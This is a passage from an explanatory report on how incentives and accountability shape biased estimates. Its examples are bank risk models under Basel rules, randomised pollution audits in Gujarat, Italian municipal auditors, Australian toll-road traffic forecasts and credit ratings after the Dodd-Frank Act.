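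The recession cannot explain this difference. Estimates based on past data are usually too low in a downturn, but the estimates with no effect on capital almost matched actual defaults in 2008 and were too high afterwards. The estimates that affected capital were too low in all five years, including during the recovery.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two banks in the same year, where only one bank had moved its loan to the new rules. Both banks were estimating the risk of the same event, since a default on one loan normally triggers default on the others. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

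The German models behind these low estimates were more biased than the rest, but they were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. This is unsurprising, because supervisors approved the better-performing models first. A model can rank borrowers correctly and still put every probability of default at half its true level.

The bias also varied with what a bank stood to gain. Banks with less capital and banks that depended more on income from lending reported lower probabilities for the same firm in the same year. The banks with the most capital showed no underestimate.

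Banks underestimated default risk most for the safest-looking quarter of loans, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. They put the default probability of these loans at 0.06 per cent on average, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. The banks had to hold €1.90 of capital per €100 lent, whereas the actual default rate would have required €6.10. Across all the model-based portfolios, Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

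Random error alone would produce part of that shortfall, as it does when governments pick the transport projects that look cheapest. But random error should also make the highest estimates too high, and even those were a little too low, so the average bias is real. The €34.7 billion is a poor measure of that bias because €24.4 billion of it comes from the safest-looking quarter. Comparing estimates for the same firm largely avoids this problem. When Behn and colleagues did this, the understatement was only about 7 per cent larger for fairly safe firms than for fairly risky ones.

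### What the interest rates suggest

Banks charged more for the loans that they reported as safer. This was also true when two banks lent to the same firm in the same year. A bank that believed its own low estimate could have offered a lower rate and taken the customer from its rival. The higher rates suggest that people in these banks knew about risks that the reported estimates left out. If so, the banks needed a reason to report the risk rather than a better method for finding it.

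The estimates could have ended up too low without anyone lying, and Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. The models partly relied on judgements about matters such as the quality of a firm's management. A loan officer who had doubts about a borrower could raise the interest rate without entering those doubts into the model. The timing fits this explanation. When a portfolio moved to the new rules, banks did not noticeably cut their estimates for existing loans, a change that supervisors would probably have spotted. Within the approved portfolios, the bias was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans still under the old rules showed no such difference.

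The interest rates are good evidence that banks did not price loans as if their low estimates were true, but they don't show how much of the bias was deliberate. The register did not record the rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from loan balances and company accounts, for only 11,759 of the records. When two banks lend to the same firm, the higher rate cannot reflect a higher chance of default, but it could reflect loan terms or bargaining power that the study's controls missed.

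### Honest explanations

The most plausible honest explanation for the low estimates is a winner's curse, which Behn and colleagues accept may have contributed. Suppose several banks assess the same firm and make random errors. The bank with the lowest risk estimate is the most likely to win the business, and only its estimate enters the register. Recorded estimates would then be too low even if no bank had deliberately lowered its own, and the problem would be concentrated in new loans, as it was. But a bank that underestimated a firm's risk should charge it less, and these banks charged more. A winner's curse also doesn't easily explain why banks short of capital reported lower estimates.

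Rigid rules could also have made the models fail, since banks needed permission to change an approved model, while loan officers could change an interest rate at any time. But loans under the advanced version of the rules, which left more to the bank, had lower risk weights and higher losses. If rigidity were the problem, that version should have worked better. This evidence is only suggestive, because the differences were mostly not statistically significant once Behn and colleagues controlled for the firm and the bank.

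The loans in these portfolios defaulted more often than others in both good and bad years. This counts against another possible explanation for their higher interest rates, that the rates compensated lenders for the risk of defaults clustering in bad years. If that were the reason, the loans should have defaulted less often than others in good years.

Banks may also have persuaded supervisors to approve their most optimistic models first. But the bias would then have affected old loans as much as new ones, and choosing models this way would itself be a response to the capital rules.

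### Why supervisors missed it

Supervisors checked hundreds of models, one at a time. Suppose a bank estimates that each of a portfolio's 500 borrowers has a 0.4 per cent chance of defaulting in a year. It would then expect two defaults a year. If the true figure is 0.6 per cent, the average will be three. But even if the bank's estimate were correct, three or more defaults would occur in about a third of years, so a supervisor looking at one portfolio could not confidently object. The bias became obvious only when Behn and colleagues pooled the loans of 45 banks over five years. They also had an estimate of the interest rates, which supervisors did not see.

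The study cannot rule out that supervisors were also too close to the banks. Either way, the German supervisors' power to refuse approval did not prevent the bias. They lacked the information to use that power well.

### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB), which now supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a much more thorough check in 2016. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, all using a common method. Investigators recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30 per cent of them severe. In models for lending to households and small firms, they found at least one severe problem with the estimates of default probability in 67 per cent of investigations, and with the estimates of loss after a default in 95 per cent.

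Poor methods were part of the problem. Many of these models were bad at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones, and banks often had too little data on large companies, which seldom default. So the German finding that models ranked borrowers well but underestimated the level of risk does not hold for all European banks.

In response to its findings, the ECB prepared 253 binding decisions with deadlines for repairs, and it could revoke a bank's permission to use a model. Almost three-quarters also included at least one limitation, such as a compulsory increase in a model's output until the bank had fixed the problem. Risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's loans and other assets weighted by risk, rose by 12 per cent for the investigated models, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, that is €22 billion of extra capital.

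The increase came partly from correcting banks' underestimates of risk, which is the explanation the ECB (2021) gave in its press release, and partly from adding margins of caution, which also raise required capital. Suppose a model gives a default probability of 0.4 per cent, the bank's own records imply 0.5, and the supervisor insists on 0.6 because the records are limited. Raising the estimate to 0.5 corrects a bias, and raising it further to 0.6 adds a margin of caution that will make it too high on average.

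The ECB's 12 per cent mixes the two. It includes limitations the ECB imposed because data were missing, as well as model changes banks had requested. The ECB also acknowledged that some findings arose because the rules had been unclear or because national supervisors had read them differently, so a bank could fail the review after doing what its previous supervisor wanted. The figure measures how much requirements rose, not how far the old estimates had fallen short of actual defaults. The review is good evidence that on-site inspection with binding powers changes what banks report, but weaker evidence that their estimates became accurate.

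### Floors under the models

Regulators have also made capital requirements depend less on banks' own estimates. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. The Committee also raised the minimum default probability that a bank may use and banned some uses of internal models where defaults are rare.

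A bank with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard weights and €50 billion under its own models needs €4 billion of capital without a floor. A floor of 72.5 per cent raises this to €5.8 billion, and the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. The floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain from biased estimates, but it does not make any estimate more accurate. It also weakens the incentive to be accurate, because a bank at the floor saves no capital by showing that its borrowers are safer than the standard weights assume.

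Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. The European Commission published *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* in July 2026, along with a staff paper of the same name that lists each jurisdiction's position.

| Jurisdiction | Floor in mid-2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 72.5% | none |
| Canada | 67.5% | frozen |
| Japan | 60% | 72.5% by March 2029 |
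| EU | 55% | 72.5% by January 2030 |
| UK | not started | starts by January 2027, 72.5% by January 2030 |
| US | not implemented | proposal to drop internal models for credit risk |

The US proposal would apply to the largest banks, which currently calculate their capital requirements in two ways, one of which relies on their own models. Orrick InfoBytes (2026), a law firm's news service, reports that the proposal would replace both with a single standardised approach. US regulators nevertheless expected this and two related proposals to modestly reduce capital in the banking system, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

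### The case for risk-sensitive rules

European banks and some of their supervisors want to weaken the floor. They argue that fixed weights are also inaccurate, and that they encourage banks to choose riskier borrowers within each category, as Basel I did. The German data support them on the first point. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €6.10 of capital per €100 for the loans they rated safest and €14.30 for those they rated riskiest. The fixed weight requires €8 for both, which is too much for the safe loans and far too little for the risky ones. The banks' ratings were therefore useful for ranking loans by risk, even though their estimates of the level of risk were wrong. Behn and colleagues still favour simpler rules with less discretion, and doubt that models run by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. They did not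 weigh the harm from the bias against the benefits of tying capital to risk.

Critics of the floor also object that the Basel Committee calibrated the standard weights using only US data. US banks pass many of their mortgages to government-sponsored enterprises, while European banks keep theirs, so the same floor affects European banks more. It is unclear how many banks the floor will constrain. The Commission's staff paper cites a European Banking Authority estimate that either the floor or a separate limit on total borrowing will constrain nearly 80 per cent of EU banks. It also cites more recent research by ECB supervisors, who expect the floor to constrain about 20 of the large banks they oversee.

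The European Commission has promised proposals on the output floor. In a factsheet, it scheduled a package of measures for the first quarter of 2027 and said that banks would keep their internal models (European Commission, 2026). Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*, reports that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting the French push for lower requirements. Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, reports that a deputy at the French supervisor argued on 1 December that the ECB's review and later repairs to the models had already dealt with unjustified variation in risk-weighted assets.

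Less variation between banks would not prove that the bias is gone, because all the banks could still be underestimating defaults. To justify a lower floor, supervisors would need to compare the repaired models' estimates with later defaults, pooling the data across banks and over several years, as Behn and colleagues did for Germany.

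## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

The evidence so far comes from rule changes that governments and regulators applied to everyone, or to projects and banks that differed from the rest in other ways, so researchers had to infer what would have happened without the changes. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator ran an experiment in which they chose at random which factories would get auditors with a reason to tell the truth. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

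The auditors were measuring pollution rather than forecasting it, so they could find the right answer by taking a sample. A second team could visit the same chimney ten days later and check roughly whether the first reading was true. Forecasts can rarely be checked so quickly, and nobody can check the stated probability of a rare disaster against a single outcome. The experiment therefore tests whether incentives affect what reviewers report, but not whether independent reviewers are better at judging an uncertain future.

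### An audit market with safeguards

The Gujarat High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the firm, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them.

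The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports and void their reports on other plants.

Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees. Proper sampling and laboratory tests cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the required samples.

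The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers went to court to have the audits scrapped, complaining that the regulator never did anything with the results. They lost in 2010, when the High Court told the regulator to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). The threat of decertification was also weak, because the regulator had to discover that a report was false before it could punish the auditor, and it did very little checking.

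### The design

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The control group of 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
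- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced and typically took place ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, 2010, they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by averaging the differences between the auditor's readings and the back-checks across pollutants. Readings that were too high could offset others that were too low, so the formula rewarded auditors more for being unbiased than for getting each reading right.

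Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. They did not warn the auditors, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. This gave the researchers an independent measure of actual pollution in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

At control plants, auditors reported that 93 per cent of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent were over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, so the plants appeared to comply without seeming suspiciously clean.

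| | Control plants | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely shown as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent and under-reporting by about 70 per cent. It did not eliminate either.

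Some of the 29 per cent may not have been the auditors' fault. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, but they had no warning of a back-check. This would not easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, and it cannot explain the difference between the groups, since plants in both knew the audit dates in advance.

About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and those plants may have polluted more than the rest. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to resemble the full sample, the estimated fall in false compliance went from 23 to 19 percentage points, which is still large.

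### What the plants did

Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and the average was 191 at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere.

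Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few control plants with extremely high readings also contributed to the result, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

The dirtiest plants were the most likely to be punished if an audit reported their pollution accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50 per cent, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

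The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would help. Retired staff of the regulator doubled visits to a random group of plants, from about two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues' report to the study's funder, gives preliminary results. Plants with extra inspections received more citations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues suggest this is because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that better audits worked better than extra inspections.

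### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Because better auditors might have volunteered for the reformed scheme, Duflo and colleagues looked at firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year (nine in 2009 and 15 in 2010). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules than under the old ones. Auditors used the same standard procedures in both groups, so differences in skill or method cannot explain this. A firm might have sent its most careful team to the plants where someone could check its work, but that would also be a response to the incentives.

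A stricter version of this comparison subtracts the back-check from each of the firm's readings to account for any real differences in pollution between the plants. This gives an estimated effect of 0.15 standard deviations, with weaker evidence (p = 0.12), partly because the researchers had back-checks for fewer than a tenth of the readings.

Unlike the British and Norwegian transport reforms, this one changed the incentives but not the method, so it is the cleanest evidence so far that accountability can reduce bias by itself. The higher fee helped auditors pay for proper sampling, but it didn't cover the full expense. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the reform raised the average fee by only about 21,000. An auditor who invented the readings would usually have earned more, unless a back-check caught them.

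### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. They argue that most of the parts would be weak alone. Auditors who are paid more but not back-checked can pocket the extra money. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency still attract customers. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to do the work.

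Auditors in the reformed group already reported higher pollution in 2009, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the other changes probably had some effect. When accuracy pay began, their reported readings rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. However, the researchers also reallocated auditors that year, which may explain part of the rise. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had one became more accurate at control plants too, perhaps because they realised those readings might also be checked.

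*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a later laboratory experiment, tested the effects of choosing the auditor and paying the auditor separately. Participants played auditors who judged a supplier's social responsibility from imperfect information. They were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, especially when the information looked bad, but not when the supplier only paid. The lenient auditors did not have a higher opinion of the supplier, so they seem to have been returning a favour rather than deceiving themselves. This suggests that a company can safely pay its reviewer if someone else chooses the reviewer, although a laboratory game cannot reproduce a market in which auditors depend on clients for years of income.

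### Random auditors for Italian municipalities

Italy has tried random selection on a much larger scale. A 2011 law replaced auditors chosen by local politicians with auditors drawn at random, and each municipality switched when its existing auditors' terms expired. The auditors' task stayed the same. The share of auditors who won a second term fell from 57 per cent before the reform to almost zero afterwards.

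Two studies of this reform found opposite effects on municipal budget surpluses. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that surpluses rose by 8 per cent and debt repayments by 9 per cent, mostly because municipalities collected more property tax. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, found that reported surpluses fell and more municipalities showed signs of financial distress. They interpreted this as more honest accounting of finances that had been poor all along. They also found fewer of the unusual digit patterns that can indicate invented figures in central and southern Italy, but not across the country as a whole.

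The choice of comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. Barone and colleagues included regions with special autonomy as controls, while Vannutelli excluded them because they set their own fiscal rules. Vannutelli's comparison seems safer for that reason. But Italy had no equivalent of the back-checks that let researchers in Gujarat compare reports directly with the truth, so neither study could do the same with the accounts.

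Vannutelli's other results help explain why choosing the auditor matters. The reform had a larger effect where the previous auditor was in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, and where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. In a newer summary, Vannutelli adds that the effect grew with the auditor's expertise, so a random draw may lose some of its benefit if it assigns less expert auditors.

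Requiring auditors to rotate is a milder reform, and the evidence for it is less encouraging. Gujarat's three-year limit had not prevented false reports, perhaps because a plant could choose another lenient firm. American companies must periodically replace the partner who leads their audit but can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. CFO Dive describes two academic studies that found no material improvement in audit quality after a change of partner. Rotation has long been debated, and *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies of it.

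### The scheme after the experiment

Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie, which funded the study, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, with random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software now assigns the auditors, so officials cannot influence the choice. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. Neither organisation lists the accuracy bonus among the changes. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) confirms that the regulator was still assigning auditors at random in 2020.

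*Other important issues* (2022), by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined audit reports on 26 industrial plants from 2017 to 2019. Only six reports gave the plant's total air pollution emissions, and five of those totals were calculated incorrectly. Some readings did not match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The regulator had not asked the auditors for the missing data or published the reports. The Comptroller concluded that this defeated the purpose of the scheme.

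The state government replied that pollution limits apply to concentrations, not total amounts, so some of these omissions may be weak evidence of dishonesty. The mismatched readings are more worrying, but the plants included refineries and power stations, while those in the experiment were mostly textile plants. Neither J-PAL nor the Comptroller compared the new audits with fresh back-checks, so it is unclear whether the gain in accuracy lasted. Duflo and colleagues had warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

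The regulator also had less capacity to act on what the auditors found. The Comptroller reports that the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018, although the number of industrial plants it supervised had more than tripled since 2008.

Other Indian authorities have adopted random assignment. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) exempted medium-risk plants from routine inspections if they submitted a yearly audit by an auditor the board picked at random. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they let project owners commission audits as well, and it is unclear how the two provisions fit together. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict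 of interest that payment can create. It also reports that almost half of the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be too few officials to act on an honest audit.

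## Toll-road forecasts and credit ratings: the effect of legal liability

The Gujarat reform paid auditors more for accurate readings, which gave them a reason to avoid errors in either direction, whereas the threat of lawsuits mainly discourages optimistic errors. Investors who lose money may sue over an optimistic estimate, but hardly anyone sues over one that was too pessimistic. Australian traffic forecasters and American credit rating agencies both faced a greater threat of lawsuits from around 2010. Some responded by refusing to supply estimates, which makes it harder to tell whether liability improved the remaining ones.

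### Traffic forecasts for Australian toll roads

Since the early 1990s, private companies have built many of Australia's toll roads and recovered the cost from drivers. They need traffic forecasts to persuade lenders and shareholders to fund construction. The Australian government's transport research bureau, BITRE (2019), cites a study of 14 toll roads whose first-year traffic averaged 45 per cent below forecast. The errors shrank over time, but traffic on some roads was still 19 per cent below forecast after six years. Another BITRE paper (2019) includes research showing that first-year traffic on toll roads internationally averaged 23 per cent below forecast. The standard deviation was 26 percentage points, so correcting the average would still have left large errors on individual roads.

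Tunnels had the worst results, as these figures from BITRE's *Toll Roads in Australia* show.

| Tunnel | Forecast vehicles a day at opening | Actual | Actual as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross City, Sydney | 85,000 | 27,000 | 32% |
| Airport Link, Brisbane | 135,000 | 47,000 | 35% |
| Lane Cove, Sydney | 104,786 | 44,420 | 42% |
| Clem7, Brisbane | 60,000 | 26,711 | 45% |

Some of the error came from the method. Goodwin (2014), in *Should consultants get sued for errors in traffic forecasts?*, recalls warning ten years earlier, with the transport economist David Hensher, that standard procedures would overestimate toll revenue. One reason was how they valued drivers' time. Suppose a A$4 toll saves 12 minutes, so it is worth paying only for drivers who value an hour at more than A$20. If eight drivers value an hour at A$15 and two value it at A$50, the average is A$22. A model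 that gives everyone the average value predicts that all ten will pay, but only two will.

Bidding added to the problem. Goodwin quotes an Australian government paper explaining that a high traffic forecast helped a bidder win, and that expensive tunnels needed high forecasts to look profitable. Even with honest forecasters, a contest like this tends to select whoever overestimates traffic the most.

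### What the Clem7 emails revealed

The builder Leighton and the bank ABN Amro set up the company RiverCity Motorway to build and run the Clem7 tunnel. Bacon (2016), in *Tunnels And Toll-Roads*, reports that the engineering firm AECOM received A$2.7 million for the traffic modelling. AECOM produced a "base case" for shareholders and a lower forecast for lenders. The 2006 public offer document contained only the base case, which predicted 90,000 vehicles a day six months after opening. Five months after opening, the tunnel carried 27,000 a day, even though the company had cut the toll for cars from a planned A$4.28 to A$2. RiverCity failed in February 2011.

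Investors sued AECOM under a law that makes experts liable if they consent to the use in such a document of material that is misleading or leaves out important bad news. They alleged that AECOM had no reasonable grounds for its forecast. Some of the internal emails that the lawsuit brought out appear in the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2016). In November 2005 one of AECOM's planners asked colleagues to tell Leighton's representative that the lower forecast was "the most realistic scenario". In July 2006 another wrote that the forecast rested on perhaps 20 key assumptions, that each had been pushed to its most favourable plausible value, and that they were unlikely to all turn out that way.

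AECOM denied that it had considered the lower forecast more realistic or the base case improbable. It said the executive responsible believed the base case was the right one to publish. The judge said the July email might be read in more than one way, and the case never reached a verdict.

The emails suggest deliberate shading, but shading can't explain the whole error. Bacon notes that even the lower forecast was far above actual traffic. The same was true of the Lane Cove Tunnel. Saulwick (2012) reports in *Compensation court fight shines a light on toll road pitfalls* that one firm predicted 187,700 cars a day by 2011, and another firm's pessimistic "downside case" was 149,900. Just over 70,000 a day used the tunnel in 2012. Publishing the cautious figures would have reduced the bias but not removed it.

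### The settlements

AECOM paid A$280 million to Clem7's creditors, according to InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*. Investors received a separate A$121 million settlement, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016). AECOM's share of that settlement is unknown because it had brought other companies into the case and the terms are confidential.

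The forecasters for the Lane Cove and Airport Link tunnels also faced lawsuits:

- **Lane Cove.** The fund manager AMP Capital sued Parsons Brinckerhoff and Booz Allen Hamilton in 2009 to recover A$80 million plus interest. Parsons Brinckerhoff replied that ABN Amro had told it to use a method for off-peak traffic that inflated the forecast. The engineering magazine ENR reports that Parsons Brinckerhoff settled for A$121 million in 2016. That is exactly the sum in the Clem7 investors' case, so the magazine may have confused the two.
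- **Airport Link.** Arup settled with investors in 2015, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Bulense Holdings Pty Ltd v Arup Pty Ltd* (2015) records. The receivers, who had taken charge of the failed tunnel company, sued Arup separately for A$2.2 billion. Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts* puts that settlement at more than A$100 million.

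The law behind the Clem7 investors' claim was already in force when AECOM allowed its forecast into the offer document, so legal liability had not prevented the error. AECOM's payment to creditors alone was about 100 times its modelling fee. A firm that expected even a 1 per cent chance of such a payment should have turned the work down, unless it counted on insurance or on further work from the same client. But the earliest of these lawsuits began in 2009, so forecasters in 2006 may have thought the risk was negligible.

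### Forecasting after the lawsuits

AECOM announced in 2015 that it would stop forecasting traffic and revenue for toll-road operators and owners in Australia. ENR reports that Parsons Brinckerhoff's new owner, WSP, said its American business did not produce such forecasts for investors, while Arup was believed to still offer them. The withdrawals may have prevented some bad forecasts, but they also took experienced firms out of the market and did not make the remaining forecasts more accurate.

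Private companies also became more reluctant to bear the risk of low traffic after the failures, according to BITRE's *Toll Roads in Australia*. Bacon, a critic of the toll-road industry, describes a new funding model that moved most of this risk to the public. Under that model, AECOM supplied the traffic projections for WestConnex, a large group of toll roads in Sydney, and won more than A$33 million of engineering work on the same project. If taxpayers bear the loss when traffic is low, there may be no investors to sue the forecaster.

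There seems to be no published comparison of Australian forecasts made before and after the lawsuits. Later traffic counts, such as Clem7's peak of 30,000 vehicles a day in 2018 (Charting Transport, *Questioning assumptions about transport trends*), mostly show how accurate the old forecasts were. Any improvement would also be hard to attribute to the lawsuits, because investors who had just lost large sums had their own reasons to question forecasts. Raymond Tillman, a forecasting consultant quoted by ENR, thought the litigation had sped up closer scrutiny that was coming anyway.

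The University of Melbourne's *Private toll roads are supposed to save taxpayers' money* argues that bidders still have an incentive to forecast high traffic, because high forecasts make a bid look stronger. In *State government left with 'raw end of the deal'*, Holmes (2026) reports planning researcher Liam Davies's view that the toll-road company Transurban used highly favourable traffic modelling to promote Melbourne's West Gate Tunnel.

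### Rating agencies and the Dodd-Frank Act

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are called investment grade, and those rated lower are called speculative. The borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later defaulted.

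In July 2010 the US Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, which made the agencies easier to sue. The agencies had long argued that ratings were opinions protected as free speech, so a plaintiff had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the new law, a plaintiff only had to show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. The act also let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate.

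Another provision concerned the registration statement, the legal document an issuer files for a public bond sale. Lawyers and accountants who consent to being quoted there as experts are liable for misleading statements, but an SEC rule had exempted rating agencies. Congress abolished the exemption, so an issuer that wanted to quote a rating now needed the agency's consent, and an agency that consented took on the same liability as other experts.

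The agencies refused, which was an immediate problem for bonds backed by pools of loans, because SEC rules required the issuer to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* describes how the refusal disrupted a sale of bonds backed by Ford car loans. The SEC's staff quickly said they would not object if issuers left the ratings out for six months. Hamilton (2010) quotes their explanation that the agencies were "not willing to provide their consent at this time". In November, the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended the concession with no end date. An industry group told Asset Securitization Report that the public market for these bonds would otherwise have closed in January.

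Congress had imposed a penalty, but the rating agencies escaped it because the market needed them. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022), ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to reverse its decision and hold the agencies responsible for false ratings. The SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* mentions a further petition from January 2023.

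### Ratings before and after the act

The agencies continued to rate corporate bonds and still faced the other new penalties. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested whether these penalties made ratings more accurate or merely more cautious. They compared 18,606 rating announcements from January 2006 to July 2010 with 8,019 from then until May 2012, all for bonds issued by American non-financial companies. They counted a speculative-grade rating as a "false warning" if the bond did not default within a year.

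| Average | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | about BB+ | about BBB− |
| False warnings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Fall in bond price around a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Fall in share price around a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% |

The apparent improvement in the first two rows coincided with companies' recovery from the recession. After adjusting for companies' finances, Dimitrov and colleagues found that the odds of a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high as before the act, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, while bond prices responded to upgrades much as before. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the agencies had lowered ratings to protect themselves, so investors learned less about a company from a downgrade.

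The false-warning result adds less than it seems to. Very few bonds default within a year, so almost every speculative rating counts as a false warning, even if the agency judged the risk correctly. The measure is therefore close to a count of speculative ratings, which Dimitrov and colleagues had already examined. The two measures are similar but gave odds of 1.19 and 1.84, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model.

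A comparison between industries is better evidence of excess caution. After the act, ratings fell in industries where Fitch was weakest and where Moody's and Standard & Poor's had the most valuable reputations to protect. The odds of a speculative rating in those industries were 2.27 times as high as before, with no significant change in other industries. Earlier research had found that competition from Fitch led the two larger agencies to inflate their ratings, so if the act had corrected inflated ratings, they should have fallen most where Fitch was strong. Dimitrov and colleagues found no similar pattern around the 2001 recession, which makes the economic cycle a less likely explanation.

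Another possible cause of the weaker response to downgrades is that the act ended an exemption that had let companies share confidential information with rating agencies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) summarises research concluding that downgrades became less timely as a result. Agencies became more likely to downgrade a company after its earnings announcement, when investors already had the news. The agencies dispute that the change made much difference to their access, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017). If it did reduce their access, downgrades could have become less informative even if agencies did not fear lawsuits, though this would not easily explain why ratings fell.

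*Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, also measured how market prices responded to rating changes, but found that ratings became more informative after the act, except for highly complex assets. The claim that liability made ratings less informative is therefore unsettled. There is better evidence that the agencies became more cautious about corporate bonds. Neither result shows how liability would have affected ratings of the mortgage-based securities that prompted the law, which Dimitrov and colleagues excluded because the market for them had changed too much.

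Caution by rating agencies can harm the companies they rate. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the act than similar companies without ratings.

### Why one-sided penalties distort estimates

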